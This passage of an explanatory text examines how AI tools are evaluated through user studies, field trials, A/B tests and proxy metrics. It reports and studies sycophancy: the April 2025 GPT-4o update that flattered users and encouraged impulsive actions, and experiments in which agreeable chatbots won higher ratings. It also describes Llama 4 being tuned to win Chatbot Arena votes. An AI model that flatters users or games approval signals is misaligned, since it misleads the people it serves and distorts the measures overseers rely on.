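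A company that has run live experiments can check how well its offline score predicts their results. If the higher-scoring version did better in 18 of 20 past experiments, the score's true success rate is probably between 70% and 97%. The count should include versions the company abandoned, and the company should repeat the check after developers have spent time optimising the score.

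## User studies and field trials

A company can compare its offline scores with the results of live experiments only if it already has customers. According to *How Researchers Could Obtain Quick and Cheap User Feedback on Their Algorithms* (Eichinger and Lamichhane, 2022), most researchers who study recommender systems don't operate one themselves, so they have to recruit people to learn how users respond. In a user study, researchers record what people do and say when asked to try a tool, often in a laboratory or through a website. In a field trial, people use the tool for real decisions in their usual surroundings.

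### Designing a study

Participants should resemble the people who will use the tool. The users of a privacy assistant include people who never open their phone's settings, and an advertisement for volunteers interested in privacy would miss them. Researchers also need enough participants with unusual needs to report their results separately.

To learn whether people benefit from a privacy assistant, researchers can compare people who have it with people who have only the phone's ordinary settings. To learn whether its predictions add anything, they can give other participants an assistant that looks the same but follows a simple rule, such as denying every request. Researchers should assign people to these groups at random, because people who choose to install a privacy assistant are probably already more careful than others, which would make the assistant look better than it is.

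| Measure | How to measure it for a privacy assistant |
|---|---|
| Effectiveness | The share of final settings that match the person's considered preference |
| Time | Minutes spent on setting up the assistant, answering its questions and correcting its mistakes |
| Satisfaction | Ratings, and whether people keep the assistant when the study ends |
| Considered preference | What people choose when researchers ask again later, with better information and no time pressure |

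These measures can disagree, so researchers should announce the most important one before the study starts. Otherwise they can report whichever looks best.

Considered preference takes the most care to measure. Researchers can check it the same way they check stored labels, by letting people decide again with better information, but some answers will change only because people are inconsistent. If 130 people decide again a week later with an explanation and 20% of their answers change, researchers can have another 130 people decide again after a week without the explanation. If 8% of the second group's answers change, the explanation accounts for only the other 12 percentage points.

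Researchers can also use the later answers to judge the assistant. If 88% of settings match those answers for people with the assistant, compared with 80% for people without it, the assistant has helped people get what they want, even if the two groups are equally satisfied. Counting only the settings that people reverse on their own would miss many mistakes, because people seldom revisit a setting.

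### How many people a study needs

A study that compares two acceptance rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, needs roughly this many people:

- People per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference between two equally good versions. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. For rates of 70% and 80%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 290 people per group.

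| Acceptance rates to tell apart | People per group |
|---|---|
| 50% and 80% | 36 |
| 70% and 80% | 290 |
| 75% and 80% | 1,090 |
| 78% and 80% | 6,500 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many people. The Carnegie Mellon field study had 49 people with the assistant and 23 without it, so it could reliably detect only very large differences, such as 83% against 50%.

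Collecting more decisions from the same people adds less information than collecting as many from new people. If 29 people make ten decisions each, and the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.3, the 290 decisions contain about as much information as one decision each from 78 people (290 divided by 1 + 9 × 0.3).

A study can need far fewer participants if each person tries both versions. If 15% of people would accept only the new version's advice and 5% only the old version's, the difference is still ten points, but about 155 people in total are enough instead of 580. But people learn from the version they try first. Researchers can randomise the order, though this doesn't help if one version changes how people use the other.

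Testing 40 versions of an assistant on 290 people each would take 11,600 participants, while scoring those versions on stored data costs almost nothing. For most developers, the practical course is to choose a few versions by their dataset scores and then test those with people.

### Developers who felt faster

Asking people whether a tool helps them is much easier than measuring whether it does, but their answers can be wrong. METR showed this in a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The developers worked on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years.

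Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for that task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and reported how long they spent on each. Most also recorded their screens.

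| Source of the estimate | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The confidence interval for the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain, but the developers' own estimate is far outside that interval.

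The developers were reasonably good at judging how long a task would take, but they misjudged how much difference AI made. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't. The difference AI makes is hard to learn from experience, because nobody does the same task both with and without it.

Becker and colleagues asked developers about time saved, which is different from satisfaction. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and a person can reasonably prefer easier work even if it takes longer. But an employer who relied on the developers' answers about time would have concluded that AI sped up their work when it had slowed it down.

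Measuring output could have been just as misleading. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code, relative to the forecast length of the task, when they could use AI. Earlier field experiments had counted lines of code or completed pull requests, which AI can increase without anyone getting more done. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by having developers define their tasks before a coin toss decided whether they could use AI.

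The developers in the trial knew their projects very well, and the projects were large and had high standards, so AI could help them less than usual. Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from this setting, and say their results are consistent with large speed-ups on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

### Newer tools and missing tasks

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with more recent tools. It paid 57 developers $50 an hour and covered more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they don't trust the results.

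| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning from the first (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, newly recruited (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Many developers were no longer willing to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

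A study can miss most of AI's benefit if developers hold back the tasks that AI speeds up. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. If AI cuts five of them to four hours each and makes no difference to the other five, it reduces the total time by 30%. But if the developer submits only one of the five faster tasks along with the other five, the measured reduction is 10%. METR thinks AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

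Surveys don't have this problem, but they again have the problem of relying on self-assessment. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. Both answers can be true, because someone might use AI to build in an hour a data display that would once have taken a week, even if the display isn't very important to the project.

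METR also has reasons to suspect exaggeration. Seven people reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR reviewed public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a fine-tuning program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because the task was fixed, participants could not withhold the tasks best suited to AI. But everyone had AI, so the pilot does not measure how much either model helps compared with working unaided, and a single task with a numerical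 score has some of the limitations of a benchmark.

A tool that saves one person time can also make more work for others. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied software work at 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. The tools raised coding productivity, but software output rose less. After firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. A trial that measured only the time developers spent writing code would leave out this extra work.

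### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial of breast cancer screening is one of the most complete field trials of an AI decision tool. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden's national programme to screening with or without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results.

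In the group screened without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, a commercial AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine.

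| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Gommers and colleagues define interval cancers as cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Their number is a useful check on the detection rate, which is only a proxy for benefit to patients. A tool could raise detection by finding slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm. If it also finds dangerous tumours earlier, fewer cancers should appear between screenings.

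The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but that is roughly 82 women compared with 93, and the difference was not statistically significant. By the formula above, reliably detecting a difference this small would take nearly 590,000 women per group. The researchers tested for non-inferiority and found that the rate with AI was not higher by more than a margin they had fixed in advance. AusDoc's headline therefore overstates what the trial established.

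Non-inferiority is still valuable here because AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44% in an earlier analysis, as ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports. A screening service short of radiologists could use the system on this evidence even if it had no effect on interval cancers.

Such evidence takes a long time to collect. The workload result appeared in 2023, but the interval cancer result required two years of follow-up. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. Even with that many women, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.052).

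The trial tested a whole workflow, so its results cannot separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks on the images. It covered only one AI system in one country. The saving in work would probably be much smaller where a single radiologist already reads each mammogram. The results also do not show whether fewer women will die of breast cancer.

### Testing medical tools in stages

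Few developers could begin with a trial of this size, and using an untested tool on so many patients would be unsafe. Morley and colleagues set out four stages for evaluating AI in health care, based on a review of 41 papers.

| Stage | Main question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | Is AI a suitable answer to this clinical problem? | Modelling, interviews, and a map of how patients move through the service |
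| Exploratory | Does the system perform well on new patients? | Tests on held-out data, then on data from other patients, then on live data from several clinics |
| Definitive | Does using it improve care? | A randomised trial |
| Post-market surveillance | Does it remain safe and effective? | Continued monitoring |

Dataset validation belongs to the exploratory stage, which received most attention in the papers. Morley and colleagues recommend that developers define the clinical outcomes they are aiming for, preferably in public, before they build the system, so that they can't switch to more convenient ones later.

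Two sets of reporting rules cover the stages that involve clinicians. DECIDE-AI is for early, small-scale tests in real clinics, which focus mainly on safety and how staff use the system. CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, is for randomised trials. Researchers following it identify the version of the system, describe how people worked with it, explain how they handled poor-quality data and analyse the system's errors. In a trial of the eye-screening tool used in Thailand, for example, researchers would have to report what happened when the tool could not read a photograph.

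These rules make a weak trial easier to recognise, but researchers can follow all of them and still enrol too few patients or measure the wrong outcome.

### Clinicians who want evidence first

A trial can show a tool's benefit only if clinicians act on its advice, but many clinicians want to see a successful trial before they follow it. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues encountered this problem in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), when they asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to choose treatments for sepsis patients drawn from past records. An AI model recommended doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

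Clinicians chose the same treatment as the model in about 42% of decisions when they saw its recommendation, and in 33% when they didn't. Its advice therefore changed few decisions. Several clinicians said they would trust the model more if a credible study showed that it improved outcomes.

Low reliance makes such a study much harder to carry out. If a model would cut deaths from 20% to 15% when clinicians always followed it, a trial would need about 900 patients per group. If clinicians followed it for a random 40% of patients, deaths would fall only to 18%, and the trial would need about 6,000 per group. A smaller trial would probably find no significant benefit, which would give clinicians another reason to ignore the model.

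Comparing patients whose doctors accepted the advice with patients whose doctors rejected it may not show whether the advice helped. Two of the clinicians suggested a similar comparison. Some clinicians were more willing to accept surprising advice when the patient seemed stable, so patients whose doctors accepted the advice could do better simply because they were less ill.

Acceptance of advice is also hard to define. Half of the clinicians treated the advice as negotiable. They might give the recommended fluid but not the vasopressor, or wait an hour or two to see whether the vasopressor was necessary. A trial that recorded only "accepted" or "rejected" would miss these partial or delayed responses.

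Researchers could require clinicians to follow the model during a trial, but the result would not show what happens when clinicians are free to ignore it. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest validating individual recommendations for particular kinds of patient and introducing them in stages, so that success at each stage builds trust in the next. The Swedish trial avoided part of the problem because the AI system determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, whether or not the radiologists trusted it.

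### Measuring a change in capability

Most of these studies measure how people perform while they have the tool. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, argue that researchers should also measure what using it does to people's abilities over time. They define a generative AI system's utility as:

- Utility = capability after using the system − capability before

Capability here is a list of indicators, such as the quality of a person's decisions and how much they remember. Researchers calculate these indicators separately for each kind of user, goal and setting. They can then combine them into a weighted total, though Mondal and Bhardwaj warn that a total can hide harm.

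"Before" can mean before a user got the tool, or it can mean their current performance without it. Suppose a programmer solves 50% of problems before getting an AI assistant, and six months later solves 80% with it but only 40% without it. The assistant adds 40 percentage points to what they can now do unaided, but their unaided ability has fallen by ten points since they got it.

In the second comparison, the assistant's measured utility has grown because the programmer has lost skill. If the programmer had also solved 80% of problems with the assistant at the start, it would have added only 30 points then. A developer who aimed to increase this measure could do so by making people more dependent on the assistant, so researchers need to report both comparisons. They also need a control group, since people's abilities change over six months for many other reasons.

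Mondal and Bhardwaj support their proposal with a collection of cases in which they say systems did well on a benchmark but failed at what mattered. They identify three recurring faults:

- Developers treat a convenient score as if it were the real goal.
- They mistake short-term performance for lasting ability.
- They report averages that hide failures for some groups.

The collection illustrates these faults well, but it is weak evidence of how common they are because it includes no comparable set of successes. The number of cases also varies within the paper, from 28 in the abstract to 25 in the main text and 24 in the caption of the table that lists all 28. Several cases, including the Epic sepsis model and the hospital algorithm that predicted cost, do not involve generative AI. At least one case, in which AI-written summaries may weaken students' memory by sparing them the effort of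 recall, describes a plausible harm rather than a measured one.

Nobody has yet shown that the full method works in practice. Its main example is an imaginary coding assistant with invented utilities of +0.4 for senior engineers and −0.3 for junior ones.

What users can do without the tool also matters more for some tools than for others. A student who can't do algebra without a tutor has gained little from the tutor, but someone who installs a privacy assistant may be happy never to think about permissions again. Losing the skill matters to that person mainly if the assistant stops working or they need to notice its mistakes.

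### Simulated users

Mondal and Bhardwaj accept that long studies of many groups are expensive, and propose using simulated users to reduce the cost. A developer gives a language model a character, a goal and a situation, such as a junior programmer working to a deadline, and has the model use the tool. The developer could then estimate long-term effects in days instead of months.

A simulated user may have the same blind spots as the tool, especially if both are language models. Mondal and Bhardwaj call this the sharpest objection to their proposal. They answer that developers should first check simulated users against data from real users, and should never approve a tool based on simulation alone.

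In the Oxford experiment on medical advice, simulated patients did better than real people, which is a reason for this caution. This kind of error can change how tools rank against each other. It would do little harm if it raised every tool's score by the same amount, because the best tool would still come first.

For example, one medical chatbot might give the right advice 90% of the time when it has all the facts and 30% of the time otherwise. A second chatbot asks follow-up questions, and is right 85% of the time when the user gives all the facts at the start and 75% of the time when they don't. If simulated patients always give all the facts but only 40% of real patients do, the results are:

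| | Simulated patients | Real patients |
|---|---|---|
| First chatbot | 90% | 54% |
| Second chatbot | 85% | 79% |

A developer who relied on the simulation would choose the wrong chatbot. Simulating 10,000 patients would reduce the margin of error to well under one percentage point, but the first chatbot's score would still be 36 points too high. Training a chatbot on simulated patients could make the problem worse, because it would learn to suit people who never forget a symptom.

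Eichinger and Lamichhane propose a different substitute that keeps real people in the study. Participants answer a questionnaire about their tastes, and software matches each of them to a similar person in a stored dataset. The participants then judge recommendations that an algorithm has already calculated for that person. This gives researchers real opinions without a live service, but it depends on a close match. A poorly matched participant may dislike recommendations that would have suited the person in the dataset. Eichinger and Lamichhane planned to test the match by showing participants the matched person's data and asking how well it reflected their own preferences.

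Developers can check simulated users in a similar way, by having them repeat a study that real people have already completed. The check is most useful if it compares where the simulated and real users went wrong as well as how often they succeeded. Simulated users who match real people on one version of a tool may not match them on the next, particularly if the new version requires users to do something new.

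## Live experiments and user ratings, and how they become targets

A developer whose tool already has many users can run an A/B test without recruiting participants. In this live experiment, the developer randomly gives each user one of two versions and compares how the two groups behave. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects what 26 experts from online platforms and universities know about such tests. It reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year.

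Users' behavior and ratings usually reflect their needs more closely than a tool's agreement with stored labels does. But companies also choose and train tools to improve both, so Goodhart's law applies to these measures too.

### The steps of an A/B test

Suppose the makers of a privacy assistant have a new version that asks fewer questions. As in a user study, they randomly assign each person to use either the old version or the new one throughout the test.

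Before the test starts, the company chooses one main measure, such as the share of users who still have the assistant switched on after four weeks. It also sets limits, often called guardrails, that the new version must not breach. For example, it might reject the new version if crashes increase or if users reverse noticeably more of its decisions, even if more users keep it switched on.

The company also decides in advance how long the test will run and how many people it needs. If 60% of users keep the old version, detecting a rise to 61% takes about 37,500 people per group, by the same formula as for user studies. A company that checks the results daily and stops as soon as they look good will often mistake random variation for an improvement.

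According to Sigerson and colleagues, a typical test lasts three days to three months. Some social media platforms can finish one in under a week, but travel sites often have to wait much longer to see a change in behaviour.

### Testing only where two models disagree

According to a summary of *150 successful machine learning models*, Booking.com compares two models using only the visitors who would see a different page under each, because the other visitors only add noise.

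Suppose two models disagree for 15% of visitors, and 10% of those visitors book with the old model and 11% with the new one. Detecting this difference takes about 14,700 of these visitors per group, which the company can get from 98,000 visitors per group. If it compared all visitors instead, the 85% for whom the models agree would dilute the difference to 0.15 percentage points, and it would need about 630,000 visitors per group.

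If the models disagree for a share *d* of visitors, the number of people needed is proportional to 1/*d*² in an ordinary test and 1/*d* in this design, so the design reduces the number more when *d* is smaller. The company has to know both models' answers for everyone in the test, including people who see only the old model's answer. A one-point gain among affected visitors is a gain of only 0.15 points across the site.

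Booking.com has a related design for measuring the effect of a slow model's delay. It adds a third group of visitors for whom the model never runs, which shows whether the model's output helps enough to make up for the delay.

The makers of a privacy assistant could use the same idea to collect considered preferences. Asking someone to reconsider a decision with full information might take several minutes, so it makes sense to ask only about requests on which two versions of the assistant disagree.

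### When a short test gives the wrong answer

People can change their behaviour after an experiment has ended. Google's advertising researchers studied "ads blindness", in which users become less inclined to click on ads. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) found that this effect depends on the quality of the ads people have already seen or clicked on.

A simple example shows how this can mislead a short test. Suppose a results page shows four ads and users click on each 2% of the time, which gives 8 clicks per 100 searches. A fifth ad raises this to 10 at first. Users then gradually learn to ignore the ads, until their tendency to click has fallen by 30%. If they learn at a steady proportional rate, with a time constant of two months, the results are:

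| Time after adding the fifth ad | Clicks per 100 searches | Change |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 10.0 | +25% |
| Two weeks | 9.3 | +17% |
| About two months | 8.1 | +1% |
| Eventually | 7.0 | −13% |

Running an ordinary test for longer doesn't solve the problem, because the direct effect of the extra ad changes with the seasons and with other product updates, and these changes can easily hide the slower effect of learning. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways to separate the direct effect from the learning effect.

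The first is to give both groups the same version at the end of the test. Any remaining difference in behaviour must come from what the two groups experienced before. The drawback is that the researchers learn nothing about this effect until the test ends, which can take months.

The second method gives results during the experiment. Each day, the researchers show the new version to a new random group who have almost always had the old one, and compare them with the people who have had the new version all along. Both groups see the same ads that day and differ only in which version they had before. For ten changes to Google's system, users' tendency to click moved towards a new level, roughly following the kind of curve in the example.

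Google used these results to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business. But they measured users' response mostly by their willingness to click on ads, which Google had a commercial reason to care about.

### How often short and long tests disagree

Complete reversals like the one in the example seem to be rare. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix tests in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Researchers at Microsoft could find no experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. The workshop participants thought published research exaggerates the problem because reversals make interesting papers.

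They agreed on some exceptions, however, including changes to content quality. Facebook ranked posts for a random group of users without certain quality signals, including one against clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. In another Facebook experiment, people who received only the most relevant notifications spent less time on the service at first but more after a year.

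A two-month follow-up could have missed both reversals. The exception also matters for decision tools, because a version that gives more pleasing but worse advice changes the tool's quality. There is little evidence on how often such reversals happen, because few companies run long experiments and they tend to stop those with very bad early results.

"Long-term" in this research usually refers to outcomes for the company, such as how many people use a service each day six months later. People may use a privacy assistant for years without finding out that it gives away their location.

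### Choosing a short-term measure

Companies that can't wait for the long-term result use a proxy that responds faster. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect in an experiment and the true effect on the long-term goal:

- Proxy quality = *r* / √(1 + *s*)

Here *r* is the correlation, across many experiments, between the true effects on the proxy and the true effects on the goal. The noise ratio *s* is the variance of the random error in one experiment divided by the variance of the proxy's true effects across experiments. Doubling the number of users halves *s*.

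Suppose clicks have an *r* of 0.5 and a noise ratio of 0.5 in a small experiment. Return visits follow the goal more closely, with an *r* of 0.9, but are much noisier, with a ratio of 8.

| | Quality of clicks | Quality of return visits |
|---|---|---|
| Small experiment | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Experiment with 16 times as many users | 0.49 | 0.73 |

The better proxy therefore depends on the size of the experiment. Tripuraneni and colleagues tested this idea on 307 past A/B tests of a recommendation system, combining three proxies with weights that varied with each experiment's size. On experiments not used to set the weights, the combination had a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.28 for an earlier method of combining proxies and 0.26 for the best single proxy. This is an improvement, but even the best proxy was only a rough guide.

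Past experiments can also make a proxy look better than it is. If one group happens to contain more enthusiastic users, its clicks and return visits will both be higher, whatever the new version does. Sigerson and colleagues suggest showing this by reshuffling users into pretend experiments with no real difference between the groups. The two measures still rise and fall together.

Sometimes a company can measure the goal during the test, but too imprecisely to rely on it alone. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, calculates how much weight to give each measure, and describes how Netflix uses the method. With the values in one of Chou's simulations, the formula puts about 93% of the weight on the proxy when each group has 1,000 users, and 11% when each has 20,000. (The proxy's effects are typically ten times as large as the goal's in this simulation, so even 11% gives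 it a substantial influence.)

These methods assume that future changes will affect the proxy and the goal in the same way as past ones. One workshop participant gave an example of how optimisation can break this link. Suppose people who are active on day 7 have usually been active on day 60 too. A team could then raise the proxy by sending everyone a notification on day 7, without giving anybody a reason to stay. This is the causal variant of Goodhart's law, and it could happen even if the proxy had predicted the goal well in hundreds of earlier experiments.

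### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

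OpenAI trains such models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI does not estimate how much the thumbs signal contributed.

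Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which it treats as a proxy for usefulness, and the results generally looked good. In a small A/B test, users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not specifically identify sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the favourable results.

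By Sunday 27 April, it was clear to OpenAI that its GPT‑4o update had been a mistake. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

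The update could pass both the offline tests and the A/B test because the offline tests did not measure sycophancy, and the A/B test measured approval, which sycophancy tends to raise. A larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. The company's A/B tests also included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so OpenAI was checking the model partly against the same kind of feedback it had used in training.

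Suppose an update raises the share of answers that users like from 80% to 84% in ordinary conversations. When users are about to make a serious mistake, the share rises from 70% to 85% because the model now agrees with them, so approval rises most where the model does the most harm.

The episode fits Goodhart's law well, but it doesn't prove that the thumbs signal caused the problem. Proving that would require training the same model with and without the signal.

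### How people rate flattering answers

Controlled experiments provide better evidence that people approve of answers that may serve them badly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first compared 11 language models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often. One set of questions came from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. When the forum had judged the person asking to be at fault, the models said that person was not at fault 51% of the time.

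The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In the first, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read an answer that either supported them or told them they were wrong. In the second, they discussed a real dispute from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot. The table shows how the sycophantic version changed their average ratings.

| | Imagined dispute | Real dispute |
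|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the answers' quality | +9% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic version more and were more willing to use it again. A team that ran an A/B test on any of these three ratings would have chosen that version. Cheng and colleagues reach the same conclusion in the published version of their paper (2026), which covers three experiments with 2,405 people.

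These experiments measured how people intended to handle a dispute, which may differ from what they later did. In the real disputes, nobody could check who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel less need to apologise. The first experiment avoids this problem because other people had judged the disputes, but its participants had nothing at stake.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them than people with the neutral one. But by the end they were less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on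 a seven-point scale), though they spent about as much time with other people as before.

The difference is small and the result was exploratory, but ratings of each conversation would have suggested the opposite, that the sycophantic chatbot was better for people. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

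Flattery can also stop people from discovering that they are wrong. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers. Of those who saw random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5% found it, nearly five times the share among those who used an ordinary chatbot. The chatbot tended to offer examples that fitted what the person already believed.

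Ratings from real use show that users notice some harms and miss others. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs ratings of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude that had a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was also above average where there was evidence that users had come to hold distorted beliefs, but well below average where users had acted on the model's influence, or adopted its value judgements, in a way that harmed them.

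One explanation is that people can see the consequences of acting on bad advice but don't know when they hold a false belief. Similarly, the developers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Ratings are therefore more useful for faults that users can detect, such as a wrong denial that stops a map from working.

Some people want a flattering chatbot, and they aren't necessarily mistaken. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy. About 10% expressed positive feelings about it, and 9.5% raised serious concerns. Some users found the support therapeutic. A person who wants comfort after a bad day may still want it on reflection, but someone deciding whether to leave a job probably wants to know about flaws in the plan. A developer can't tell from a single thumbs-up which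 of these needs the answer met.

### Chatbot Arena

User votes can also become a target for a whole industry. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. If one model's score is *D* points higher than another's, the expected chance that it wins a vote between them is:

- Chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

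A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes. The site's ranking became one of the most widely quoted in AI, and companies began to cite it when they launched models.

In April 2025, Meta announced its model Llama 4 Maverick with an Arena score of 1417, which put it in second place. The score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. When Arena tested the version that people could download, it came 32nd. Arena's operators said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the experimental model to suit human preferences. They published more than 2,000 of the votes with the models' answers and updated their rules.

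Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test many versions privately and reveal only the results they liked. Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models (models anyone can download) had received 29.7% between them. In their experiment, training a model on Arena data roughly doubled its success rate on an automatic test built from the site's questions.

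The operators replied that the paper contained factual errors and understated the share of votes that involved open models. They said that any company could submit models for private testing, and that this helped companies learn what people prefer. They also said that they published only the score of the model a company released, rather than its highest score from testing.

The last point answers part of the criticism, because a lead that came from luck disappears as new votes come in after release. But new votes don't remove the effect of choosing the version that best suits the site's voters, who may prefer long, confident or flattering answers. The operators have since adjusted their standard ranking for length and formatting, two known ways to win votes without giving a better answer. These adjustments don't correct for votes won by false answers that are well phrased.

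The Llama 4 case is clear evidence that a company tuned a model for votes and that the high score didn't apply to the model it released. It doesn't show how much worse the ranking as a whole has become at measuring what users need.

### Using several measures

A common suggestion for limiting the damage is to replace one score with several. Thomas and Uminsky recommend this partly because several measures are harder to manipulate at once. Their example is the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and used seven criteria, including quality of work and service to clients.

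Tracking several measures helps much less if a company averages them into one score. Suppose an update raises approval by six points, lowers honesty by three and leaves speed unchanged. The average rises by one point, so the update passes. A separate rule that honesty must not fall by more than one point would block it.

Adding many such limits makes false alarms more likely, however. If a company sets 20 independent limits and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless update has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of setting off at least one. The company will then get used to overriding the alarms, unless it uses fewer limits or allows wider margins.

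Where measures come from matters at least as much as how many there are. Thomas and Uminsky describe a target for waiting times in English emergency departments in the 2000s. Some hospitals met it by making patients wait in ambulances or moving staff from cancelled operations. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of surveyed patients said they had been. The survey revealed the discrepancy because its results didn't come from the hospitals.

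Tripuraneni and colleagues showed that a combination of proxies can predict a long-term goal slightly better than any single proxy, but they did not test whether this would still be true after developers had spent a year trying to raise the combined measure.

### Judgement, audits and participation

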